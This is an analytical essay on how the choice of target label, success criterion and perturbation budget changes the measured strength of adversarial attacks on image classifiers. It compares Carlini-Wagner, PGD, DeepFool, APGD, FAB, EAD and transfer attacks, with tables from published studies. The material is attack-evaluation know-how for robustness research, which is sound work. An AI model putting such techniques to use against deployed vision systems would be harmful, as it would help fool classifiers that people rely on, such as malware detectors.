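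Real distances aren't independent, and the rules can differ considerably even with 10 labels. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions on MNIST, the hardest label took a perturbation about three times as large as the easiest. But a random wrong label has a one in nine chance of being the nearest when there are 10 labels, and a one in 999 chance when there are 1,000.

ImageNet also has many groups of similar labels, including 130 labels for dogs and their relatives. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial examples made with PGD and Carlini-Wagner that also fooled a second model. The second model gave 59.6% of them one of the two wrong labels in its top three for the original image. Of the examples made from images of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% received another label from the same group, whereas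 a random label would fall in that group 13% of the time. The easiest wrong labels to reach are thus usually those that the model already ranks highly for the original image, while a random ImageNet label is usually for something quite different.

Classifiers with more labels also tend to be easier to fool with an untargeted attack. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives an upper limit on robustness that becomes stricter as the number of equally common classes grows. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by merging some labels into an "other" label and training new models. To keep the comparison fair, it counted only errors into or out of one chosen class. Reducing the number of labels from 10 to 6 hardly improved robustness, but reducing it to 4 or 2 improved robustness considerably.

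## Can the choice of target label change which attack looks best?

Yes, the target rule affects some attacks much more than others, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores, even among strong attacks. An attack with a crude search, for example, may do well when any wrong label counts but fail completely when it has to reach a distant one.

### Perturbation sizes under easy and hard rules

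Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with older ones on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network Inception v3 classified correctly. Two of the older attacks follow the sign of the gradient, in one step or in many, and normally have a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner turned them into minimum-norm attacks by searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives the mean perturbation sizes over the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

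| Attack | Norm | Untargeted | Random label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | no targeted version | no targeted version |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Gradient sign, one step | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Gradient sign, iterative | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

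The column headings follow the paper's table. Its text describes the two outer columns differently, as the easiest and hardest of 100 random labels, so the exact rule for choosing those labels is uncertain.

The Carlini-Wagner perturbations for the least likely label were seven times as large as the untargeted ones in L2, and more than a hundred times as large in L0. The differences were smaller on datasets with ten labels. The mean L2 sizes for the easiest label, a random label and the hardest label were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 on CIFAR-10, and 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 on MNIST. These networks are old, and the sizes would be different on newer ones, but a mean perturbation size is hard to interpret on any network if the paper doesn't state how the target labels were chosen.

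An untargeted comparison in L∞ would have made the three attacks look equally good, with a score of 0.004 each, but only because the task was too easy to separate them. That score is one grey level out of 255. Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole grey levels, and their iterative gradient-sign attack moved in steps of about one level, so neither that attack nor their own could have scored lower.

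The one-step attack reached its target on 2% of the images with random labels and on none with the least likely label. (The one-step attack in the DEEPSEC dispute had the same weakness.) The iterative attack still succeeded on 98% of the images, but its perturbations were three times as large as Carlini and Wagner's.

The L0 results on MNIST show the same pattern. JSMA, an older attack that picks pixels greedily, changed 2.4 times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack for the easiest target label, 3.5 times as many for a random label and 5.5 times for the hardest.

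Mixing rules for choosing the target label within one table can rank two attacks in the wrong order. DeepFool's mean perturbation of 0.91 on ImageNet is nearly three times the mean for untargeted Carlini-Wagner, but slightly below the mean for Carlini-Wagner with random targets. An evaluator who ran each attack in the form its library offered, DeepFool untargeted and Carlini-Wagner with random targets, would conclude that DeepFool finds smaller perturbations.

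### When two attacks swap places

The order can also change when both attacks follow the same rule. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack and the iterative gradient-sign attack both succeeded on every image, with these mean sizes:

| L∞ attack | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Gradient sign, iterative | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

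The result for the easiest label is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. The first two differences are small, at about a third and a quarter of a grey level, and only the difference for the hardest label reaches a whole level.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* contains a clearer reversal. One of its ImageNet models was trained with logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. In the untargeted results given earlier, Carlini-Wagner beat DDN on this model, with a median L2 size of 0.10 against 0.15. When the attacks had to reach a given label, DDN beat Carlini-Wagner, with a median of 0.58 against 0.70. Both attacks were extensively tuned, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation. On the other ImageNet model, an ordinary ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner was ahead in both cases.

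A harder rule for choosing the target label doesn't always widen the gap between attacks. On the adversarially trained MNIST model in the same study, the Carlini-Wagner median was 2.8 times that of the boundary-following attack BB, with or without a target label. On ResNet-50, DDN's median was 1.8 times BB's in untargeted attacks and 1.6 times in targeted ones. Hard targets reveal the weakness of attacks that can't adjust their direction as they go, such as one-step attacks, but they may not separate two good iterative attacks any better than an easy rule does.

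The most extensive reversal concerns a fixed-budget attack and a minimum-norm attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested APGD and FAB in untargeted and targeted versions. Each untargeted version had five random restarts. Each targeted version made nine runs, one towards each of the nine most probable wrong labels. Any error within the budget counted as a success. The next table counts the CIFAR-10 models on which each attack left the lower accuracy:

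| Models and budget | Untargeted versions | Targeted versions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 models, L∞, 8/255 | FAB on all 24 | APGD on 19, FAB on 4, one tie |
| 5 models, L2, 0.5 | FAB on all 5 | APGD on all 5 |

FAB looks stronger than APGD in the untargeted results, but APGD usually looks stronger in the targeted ones. This is probably because untargeted FAB already estimates the distance to every wrong label's boundary at each step, while untargeted APGD follows whichever wrong label currently scores highest. Targeting specific labels therefore gives APGD information that FAB already uses. On these 24 models, targeting lowered accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points under APGD and up to 4.7 under FAB.

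Most of the margins between the two targeted versions are about half a percentage point or less, though half a point is still 50 images in a test set of 10,000. APGD's untargeted and targeted losses also scale the logit gap differently, which may have contributed to the change.

The target rule can also affect the ranking of defences. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks that another group had adversarially trained, one of which had extra blocks for removing noise. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, the denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted, which changes its target at each restart.

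The group that built the networks had reported an advantage for the denoising one under attacks with random targets. Both findings can be true, because the extra blocks may make a typical wrong label harder to reach without making the easiest one harder. Gowal and colleagues suggest that fewer wrong labels can be reached on the denoising network, so ordinary PGD more often moves toward a label it can't reach.

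The apparent benefit of defensive distillation also varied with the rule for choosing the target label. On MNIST, the mean L2 size of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations was 25% larger on the distilled network than on the undistilled one for the easiest label, but 12% larger for the hardest.

### Reaching the chosen label or causing any error

A targeted attack can end in three ways. The classifier may give the chosen label t, some other wrong label, or still the correct label y. The strict criterion for success is C(x + δ) = t, and the loose one is C(x + δ) ≠ y. Suppose two attacks aim at the same labels on 100 images within the same budget:

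| Attack | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 55 |

B reaches the chosen label more often than A, 40% to 30%, but A causes more errors, 55% to 45%. If a paper reports only the classifier's accuracy under a targeted attack, subtracting it from 100% gives the error rate, which may be much higher than the rate at which the attack reaches the chosen label.

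Carlini and Wagner use the strict criterion. Scionis et al. and Gowal et al. use the loose one because they use the target only to guide the search.

For a minimum-norm attack, the criterion also affects the recorded size. In the earlier linear example, the least likely label has a logit gap of 12 and a distance of 3.0, and the third most probable label has a gap of 3 and a distance of 0.6. The angle between the two directions is 60 degrees, so an attack that moves straight towards the least likely label closes the third label's gap at a rate of 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 per unit of distance. The classifier therefore makes an error within a distance of 3/2.5 = 1.2, but it can't predict the least likely label until the distance is at least about 3.17.

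A program that saves the smallest perturbation causing any error would record 1.2 or less, while one that requires the chosen label would record at least 3.17. Anyone combining attacks from two libraries therefore needs to check what each library saves. The safest method is to reclassify the stored examples and apply the same criterion to all of them.

### Are targeted attacks the stronger ones?

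Researchers have given opposite answers, partly because they use "stronger" in different senses. Let dₜ(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give label t. The minimal distance for an untargeted attack is then

d(x) = min { dₜ(x) : t ≠ y }

The smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification is never larger than the smallest one that causes a particular misclassification. With perfect attacks, the untargeted success rate is therefore at least as high as the targeted rate at every perturbation budget.

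Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful". They are comparing what the attacks can achieve. An attacker who can make the model output any chosen label can also make it output a wrong one, but the reverse isn't true.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treats this as a factual claim and sets it against a 2018 report on an attack competition, which had found targeted attacks much weaker. Lindqvist then tested the question on small networks. These are the accuracies that the attacks left on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 84.3% of clean images correctly:

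| Attack | Random target label | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| PGD, ε = 8 grey levels | 44.9% | 10.9% |

Lindqvist concludes that untargeted attacks are stronger. The PGD row supports this if "stronger" means lower accuracy at a fixed budget, because a budget large enough to reach the easiest label may be too small to reach a random one.

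The Carlini-Wagner rows are poor evidence. That attack has no size limit, and Carlini and Wagner reached every random target on a CIFAR-10 network with a similar accuracy of 80%. Lindqvist's targeted runs should therefore have reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Accuracy was 84.0%, which means the runs caused almost no errors, so something in their settings or code was almost certainly wrong. For this attack, Lindqvist should have measured how much larger the targeted perturbations were.

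With real attacks, a set of targeted runs can beat one untargeted run. Carlini and colleagues give a practical reason for this, in addition to the one in the linear example. Many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another label. These aims are not exact opposites, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both.

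### A budget matched under one rule does not fit another

The choice of target label matters more when an evaluator matches perturbation sizes. Suppose an evaluator runs an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, sets PGD's budget to that attack's mean L2 perturbation of 0.32, and then aims PGD at the least likely labels. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations averaging 2.22 to reach those labels, so PGD would fail on most images even with a perfect search.

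The five-image example shows how large the effect can be. Its minimal distances were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.0. Multiplying them by 0.32, 0.96 and 2.22 gives three sets of distances with the same means as the ImageNet results. A perfect bounded attack would then have these success rates:

| Rule for the bounded attack | Budget 0.32 (untargeted mean) | Budget 0.96 (random mean) | Budget 2.22 (least likely mean) |
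|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Random label | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Least likely label | 0% | 40% | 80% |

A perfect unbounded attack succeeds on every image in all nine cases. The bounded attack scores 80% when the rules agree, and matching the mean accounts for the missing 20 points. When the rules disagree, its score can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even though its search is equally good in every case.

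The opposite mismatch makes the bounded attack's task too easy. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.32/2.22, or about 14%, of the ImageNet images can have an untargeted minimal distance of 2.22 or more. An untargeted PGD attack with a budget of 2.22 could therefore succeed on at least 85% of the images if its search were perfect.

A common threshold needs the same care. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* set separate L∞ budgets for untargeted and targeted attacks, aiming for budgets at which the best attack would leave about half the images correctly classified. These were 0.0006 and 0.002 for ResNet-50, and 0.03 and 0.06 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

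For the logit-pairing model, the budget was 0.0015 in the untargeted test and 0.04 in the targeted test. In the untargeted test, BB failed on 42.5% of the images and two versions of PGD failed on about 53%. In the targeted test, all three attacks failed on only 0.6% to 1.5%, and PGD with the Adam optimiser came first, ahead of BB by three images in 1,000. This change of order is weak evidence about which attack is better, because the targeted budget was far too large and all three attacks succeeded on almost every image.

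Evaluators therefore have to fix the rule before they match sizes, and they should fix the individual labels as well. If each attack draws its own random labels, one may get easier targets by luck. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the distances to the wrong labels are normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 images and separate draws, the means of two identical attacks would typically differ by about 2%, which is more than the difference between FAB and Carlini-Wagner on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Evaluators can remove this error by drawing the labels once and giving both attacks the same list.

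The second most likely and least likely labels depend on the model, so the same rule can select different targets for two defences. A saved list of random labels stays the same for every model, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference in results comes from the defence or from a change of target.

### Targeted runs in an untargeted evaluation

Targeted runs are also useful when the evaluator doesn't care which error occurs. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD using the same amount of computation. MultiTargeted had 20 restarts for each of T target labels, and ordinary PGD had 20T restarts, all with 200 steps. They tuned ordinary PGD's settings for each model but used the same MultiTargeted settings throughout. On three of the four CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted was clearly better even when it targeted only the two most probable wrong labels.

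In longer runs of 180,000 steps per image for each method, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of one well-known adversarially trained model to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. For a TRADES model, the accuracies were 53.70% and 53.07%. These differences are modest, but ordinary PGD had stopped improving with more restarts, so more computing would probably not have closed the gap.

The comparison that led to AutoAttack's design supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD left a lower accuracy than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB left a lower accuracy than untargeted FAB in 29 of 32. However, targeted APGD took 80% more steps than untargeted APGD, because it used nine runs of 100 iterations instead of five.

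On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better, in six of nine cases for APGD and eight of nine for FAB. Gowal and colleagues had also found ordinary PGD slightly better on an MNIST model. They attribute this to the model being highly nonlinear near the images. A search can then get stuck even when it aims at the right label, and extra random restarts help more than extra target labels.

AutoAttack uses targeted runs for FAB and for one of its two versions of APGD. It leaves the other version untargeted, partly because that version gave the best results on defences that use randomness. On an image that resists every attack, the targeted runs take nearly half of AutoAttack's passes through the model. Images on which an early attack succeeds need far fewer passes.

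The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues show how large the total has to be before targeted runs are worth including. No label could receive more queries than a more probable one. These are the queries per image that went to runs aimed at the nine most probable wrong labels:

| Total queries | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 2,800 | 0 | 2,200 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 5,200 | 0 | 4,700 | 100 |

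Targeting was thus useful in L0 and L2 once the ensemble had covered the basic attacks, but almost worthless in the other two norms. ALMA partly explains the L2 share. It received 2,000 of the 4,700 queries and had no random restarts in the pool, so targeting different labels was the only way to run it more than once.

The L∞ result seems to conflict with the gains Gowal and colleagues found. One difference is that they compared targeted runs with more restarts of a single attack, while the ensembles could also spend queries on other attacks. The ensembles may also have used too few targeted runs in L∞. AutoAttack, which relies heavily on targeted runs, was slightly stronger than the largest ensemble at the usual L∞ budget.

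### Choosing a rule

If a defence is meant to prevent all errors within a budget, the evaluator should count any error and use both untargeted and targeted runs. A single targeted run per image would be a poor test, because failing to make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane doesn't show that it wouldn't label the dog as a wolf. If there are too many labels to try them all, the best targets are those with a high predicted probability or a small estimated distance from the image.

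If only one kind of error does harm, the evaluator should count only attacks that cause that error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious program as harmless, while the opposite mistake may not matter. If that mistake is easier to cause, including it would lower the mean perturbation size even though it poses no real danger.

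Random target labels are a good second test, alongside an untargeted one, for ranking attacks by how well they search. They avoid ties like the one at a single grey level on ImageNet, and every attack can use the same list. Targeting the least likely label is a harder test of whether an attack can steer the model to a chosen label, but the attack that wins there may not be the best at finding the nearest error. If the untargeted and random-label tests rank the attacks differently, the paper should report both rankings, since each is correct for its own task.

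Using the hardest label is appropriate for testing the claim that an attacker can force every possible error on an image. This requires K − 1 runs per image, one for each wrong label, and the result can depend on a single run that finds a poor solution. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of ending with a perturbation far larger than necessary. With nine wrong labels, this happens in at least one run on about 61% of the images, and the largest perturbation may well come from that run. Using the easiest label is much less sensitive to these failures because it keeps only the smallest perturbation.

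When the only available result for a rival attack is a published mean, the evaluator has to use the same rule for choosing target labels and the same success criterion that produced it. If the paper doesn't state them, the mean can't be used to rank the attacks, and the only reliable remedy is to rerun the rival attack.

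## How should sizes be matched when the attack is tested on a different model?

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the victim. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's parameters, so transfer is a realistic threat and a common test of defences. But this test puts attacks that minimise perturbation size at a disadvantage, because smaller perturbations are less likely to fool the victim.

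### Why minimal perturbations seldom transfer

The linear example extends easily to two models. Let the logit gap be m − w·δ on the surrogate and m′ − w′·δ on the victim. Both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack move along w, the best direction on the surrogate. If θ is the angle between w and w′, and is less than 90 degrees, a perturbation of length s lowers the victim's gap by s‖w′‖ cos θ. The victim therefore makes an error once

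s > d′ / cos θ

where d′ = m′/‖w′‖ is the victim's own minimal distance.

Suppose m = 4 and ‖w‖ = 2, so the surrogate's minimal distance is 2. Let the victim's minimal distance also be 2, with an angle of 48 degrees between the two models' gradients (cos θ = 2/3). The perturbation must then be longer than 3 to fool the victim. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at 2 and fails, while PGD with an L2 budget of 4 continues to 4 and succeeds. Both perturbations point in the same direction, so we can't tell from this result which attack searches better.

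Applying a common threshold doesn't help. With a threshold of 4, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation counts as small enough, but its size is still 2 and it still fails to fool the victim. An adversarial example of size 2 on the surrogate proves that the surrogate can be fooled at every budget from 2 upwards. This doesn't carry over to the victim, because the attacker would have needed to use the rest of the budget to fool it. Sorting the sizes from one run at κ = 0 therefore doesn't produce a robustness curve for the victim. Projection doesn't help either, because it only shortens perturbations.

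PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss also stops at the surrogate's decision boundary when κ = 0, so a transfer test with this loss needs a positive κ.

Rounding the pixel values to save the image can make a minimal perturbation fail even on the surrogate model, as *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out.

### Raising κ to match the size

In the linear case, κ adds κ/‖w‖ to the size of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation. In the example, κ = 4 adds 2 and makes the perturbation identical to PGD's. This extra size is unnecessary when evaluators test an attack on the model it was designed to fool. In a transfer test, it serves the same purpose as the part of PGD's budget beyond what is needed to fool the original model, so raising κ until the average sizes are equal is a reasonable way to match the two attacks.

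Lowering PGD's budget to the average size at κ = 0 is not equivalent. The five images used earlier have minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0 on the surrogate. Suppose ‖w‖ = 2 on all of them, and the victim needs perturbations one and a half times as long in the surrogate's direction. If PGD's budget is always the mean Carlini-Wagner size, the success rates on the victim are:

| κ | Carlini-Wagner sizes | Mean | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
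|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 3.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 4.0 | 2.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 5.0 | 3.0 | 100% | 80% |

At κ = 0, matching the mean size favours PGD, whereas on the surrogate it favoured the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each Carlini-Wagner perturbation is only just large enough to fool the surrogate, which is too small to fool this victim on any of the five images. At κ = 2 the attacks tie, as they should, since they use the same directions. At κ = 4 the Carlini-Wagner attack wins because it can still use a larger perturbation on the hardest image.

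An evaluator could remove this last difference by choosing κ separately for each image, so that every perturbation has size ε. It would take less computation to rescale all the finished perturbations to size ε instead. Rescaling was risky when the result had to fool the surrogate, but a transfer attack only has to fool the victim.

The same κ increases the perturbation size by different amounts on different surrogates, because its effect depends on the scale of their logits. Evaluators therefore have to measure the sizes and adjust κ for each surrogate until they match. They should average the size over all the images they attacked, not only those on which the transfer succeeded.

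### How transfer rates change with κ

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, to test how κ affects transfer. They computed adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

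This shows that distillation doesn't stop transfer. It is weaker evidence that confidence itself makes an example transfer, because the perturbations grew at the same time. Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018) likewise note in *CAAD 2018* that high-confidence attacks often produce larger perturbations and transfer better. An experiment would have to vary the confidence while keeping the perturbation size fixed to separate the two effects.

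Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the test on a distilled MNIST network and reported the perturbation sizes as well. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective and minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0 this is the Carlini-Wagner attack. With β = 0.001, the value in their tests, each iteration moves every pixel back towards its original value by 0.001 and resets it completely if it was already closer than that. This produces sparser perturbations. The table compares the two attacks with random target labels, using the EAD version that keeps the example with the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty:

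| κ | Carlini-Wagner: success | L2 | L∞ | EAD: success | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 0.75 | 37.0% | 2.99 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 62.9% | 3.84 | 0.81 | 58.0% | 3.45 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 0.85 | 76.3% | 3.91 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 0.92 | 95.2% | 4.81 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 0.95 | 98.6% | 5.76 | 0.98 |

At each κ up to 30 in the table, the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred more often than EAD, but its perturbations were also 6% to 11% larger in L2 norm. At equal L2 size, EAD transfers more often. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 62.9% of the images when its perturbations had a mean L2 size of 3.84, and interpolating between the rows for EAD gives about 73% at that size.

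The comparison also depends on the norm. At an L∞ size of 0.85, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 78%, while interpolation gives only about 64% for EAD, which makes larger changes to single pixels. EAD has a clear advantage in L2 and in L1, where its perturbations were smaller in every row above, but in L∞ its advantage appears only for large perturbations.

These sizes are averages over only the examples that fooled the distilled network, so they need some caution. At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack's mean L2 size was 1.03 over the 1.1% of examples that transferred, compared with 1.97 over all the examples in the test on the undefended network. This selection probably doesn't explain EAD's advantage in L2, because at κ = 40 EAD's average was still smaller even though it covered more images, presumably including harder ones.

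The clearest difference was on the hardest target labels. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate never exceeded 30.5%, with a mean L2 size of 8.07, while EAD reached 86.2% with a size of 7.90. But perturbations that large are close to the distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with another label, so some of these images may no longer have a clear correct label.

Raising κ eventually stops improving the success rate. With random labels, the Carlini-Wagner success rate fell from 87.4% at κ = 40 to 67.9% at κ = 60. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser can no longer reach so large a margin. The perturbation also grows faster than the linear formula predicts. For the easiest label, where the attack fooled the victim on every image from κ = 35 upwards, raising κ from 35 to 40 added 0.24 to the mean L2 size, and raising it from 55 to 60 added 0.42, probably because more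 and more pixels had reached the limits of their range.

Chen and colleagues also report that iterative gradient-sign attacks and their L1 and L2 versions transferred less than 2% of the time with random labels. They attribute this to the attacks having no parameter like κ, but the budget ε is one. In their main comparison, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, and the perturbation sizes in the transfer test suggest they reused those examples. If so, the test compared minimal perturbations from the gradient attacks with deliberately enlarged ones from EAD and Carlini-Wagner, which is the same mistake as comparing PGD with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, but with the roles reversed.

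### Recent benchmarks at a fixed budget

Most research on transfer now avoids the question of κ by giving every attack the same L∞ budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them by category under common settings. For the untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, ten iterations for iterative attacks and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 surrogate. These are the success rates of some of the gradient-based attacks, with the last column averaging their results for seven other networks and five defences:

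| Attack | On the surrogate | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Gradient sign, iterative (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7% | 31.0% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 65.4% |

The one-step attack is far weaker than the iterative one on the surrogate but stronger on other models. The later variants AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM both did worse than the momentum attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies may not have compared attacks fairly.

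Attacks with the same L∞ budget can still produce perturbations of different L2 sizes. The one-step attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16 grey levels, whereas the iterative attack moves some values back and forth, so they end up well inside the limit. Based on the peak signal-to-noise ratios reported in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the typical change to a pixel value at 16/255 was about 9.5 grey levels for PGD and 11.5 for the momentum attack. Some of the momentum attack's advantage may therefore come from its larger L2 perturbations.

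Dai and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare transfer attacks at equal success rates instead of at one ε. In an earlier benchmark of 23 attacks at ε = 16/255, almost all damaged images more visibly than PGD did. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern at that budget with a ResNet-50 surrogate. PGD scored 0.155 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network's features, while another attack, OPS, scored 0.293. But PGD's success rate was only 32%, compared with 96% for OPS.

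They then ran the attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% at much smaller budgets, and at that point their images were better than PGD's on the reported quality measures. Matching the success rate thus reversed the ranking by visibility. (The 32% is an average over seven victims and the surrogate itself. If PGD fooled the surrogate almost every time, its success rate on the victims was only about 22%.)

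Their own method, ST, keeps a fixed budget but penalizes the largest change to any value, which in practice reduces the number of values that reach the limit. Adding ST to the momentum attack at 16/255 raised the success rate slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%, and reduced the typical change to a pixel value by about a quarter. Both versions used the full L∞ budget, so comparing their L∞ sizes would not have shown this reduction.

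The effect of perturbation size on transfer success varies greatly between studies. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a conventional attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 5% of the time at a budget of 4/255, 15% at 8/255 and 43% at 16/255. By contrast, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that a 16-fold increase in the budget raised transfer success between convolutional networks for medical images only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Three quarters of those attacks already succeeded at the smallest budget, so the success rate had less room to rise. An evaluator can't tell which pattern applies without testing several budgets.

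*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers are moving from the usual budget of 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed fairly easily at 16/255. When reporting results across budgets, it is useful to express an improvement as the increase in budget that would have the same effect. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), an addition to the momentum attack made it more successful at 8/255 than the original was at 10/255. The same held for 10/255 against 12/255 and for 12/255 against 14/255, so over that range the addition helped at least as much as raising the budget by 2/255.

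### Target labels at a fixed budget

When the perturbation size is fixed, a harder target label lowers the success rate or increases the number of queries needed. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* with BASES, an attack that combines transfer with feedback from the victim model. BASES runs PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss on a weighted combination of 20 surrogates and tries the result on the victim. If it fails, BASES makes one perturbation with a surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, tries both, and keeps the one that brings the victim closer to the target label. It then does the same with the next surrogate.

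Cai and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 on 100 images, with three ways of choosing the target. The L∞ budget in their main experiments was 16/255.

| Target label | Mean confidence before the attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most probable | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Assigned by the dataset | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least likely | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

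With the second most probable label, 98 of the 100 images needed only one query, which amounts to ordinary transfer without feedback. The median was one query for all three rules, so the difference between them comes from a minority of difficult images.

The mean of 2.20 probably leaves out the three failures, because no image in that row needed more than 15 queries and BASES stops only after about 50. Counting each failure as 50 queries would raise the mean to about 3.6. The mean also counts only queries to the victim model. If BASES used ten PGD steps, as its settings suggest, each query also required 400 forward and backward passes through the surrogates.

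The test probably understates how much the target label matters in ordinary transfer attacks, because the surrogates included two larger networks from the victim's family and feedback from the victim corrected most of the initial failures. Cai and colleagues cite success rates of up to 87.9% for an untargeted momentum attack and at most about 20% for a targeted one.

In a Carlini-Wagner attack, the target label still affects the perturbation size when κ is high. In the MNIST tests of Chen and colleagues, successful perturbations at κ = 35 had a mean L2 size of 3.01 for the easiest target label, 4.58 for a random one and 8.07 for the hardest. So a κ that matches PGD's perturbation size under one rule for choosing the target will not match it under another.

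### Equal sizes can still look different

Matching the mean perturbation size leaves the spread of sizes unequal. In the five-image example, that alone created a gap of 20 percentage points between two identical search directions. Giving every perturbation the same size removes this problem but not differences in how the noise looks.

In Dai and colleagues' results at an L∞ limit of 16/255, an attack called MDCSMEF changed pixel values by about 10.0 grey levels and PGD by 9.5, so the two were nearly equal in L2 as well as L∞. MDCSMEF succeeded 81% of the time and PGD 32%, a gap too large for the small difference in size to explain. But MDCSMEF's images were also 38% worse on LPIPS, so whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the attacker has to stay within a norm limit or keep a human observer from noticing the change.

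If attacks are matched on a perceptual score instead, the choice of score can change which attack looks better. When both attacks used a vision transformer as the surrogate and succeeded about 63% of the time, CAME scored slightly better than TESSER on LPIPS (0.156 against 0.162) but worse on NIQE (6.40 against 5.32), which rates how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original. Dai and colleagues used several such measures for this reason, but they didn't ask people to judge the images, so it is unclear which attack a person would be more likely to notice.
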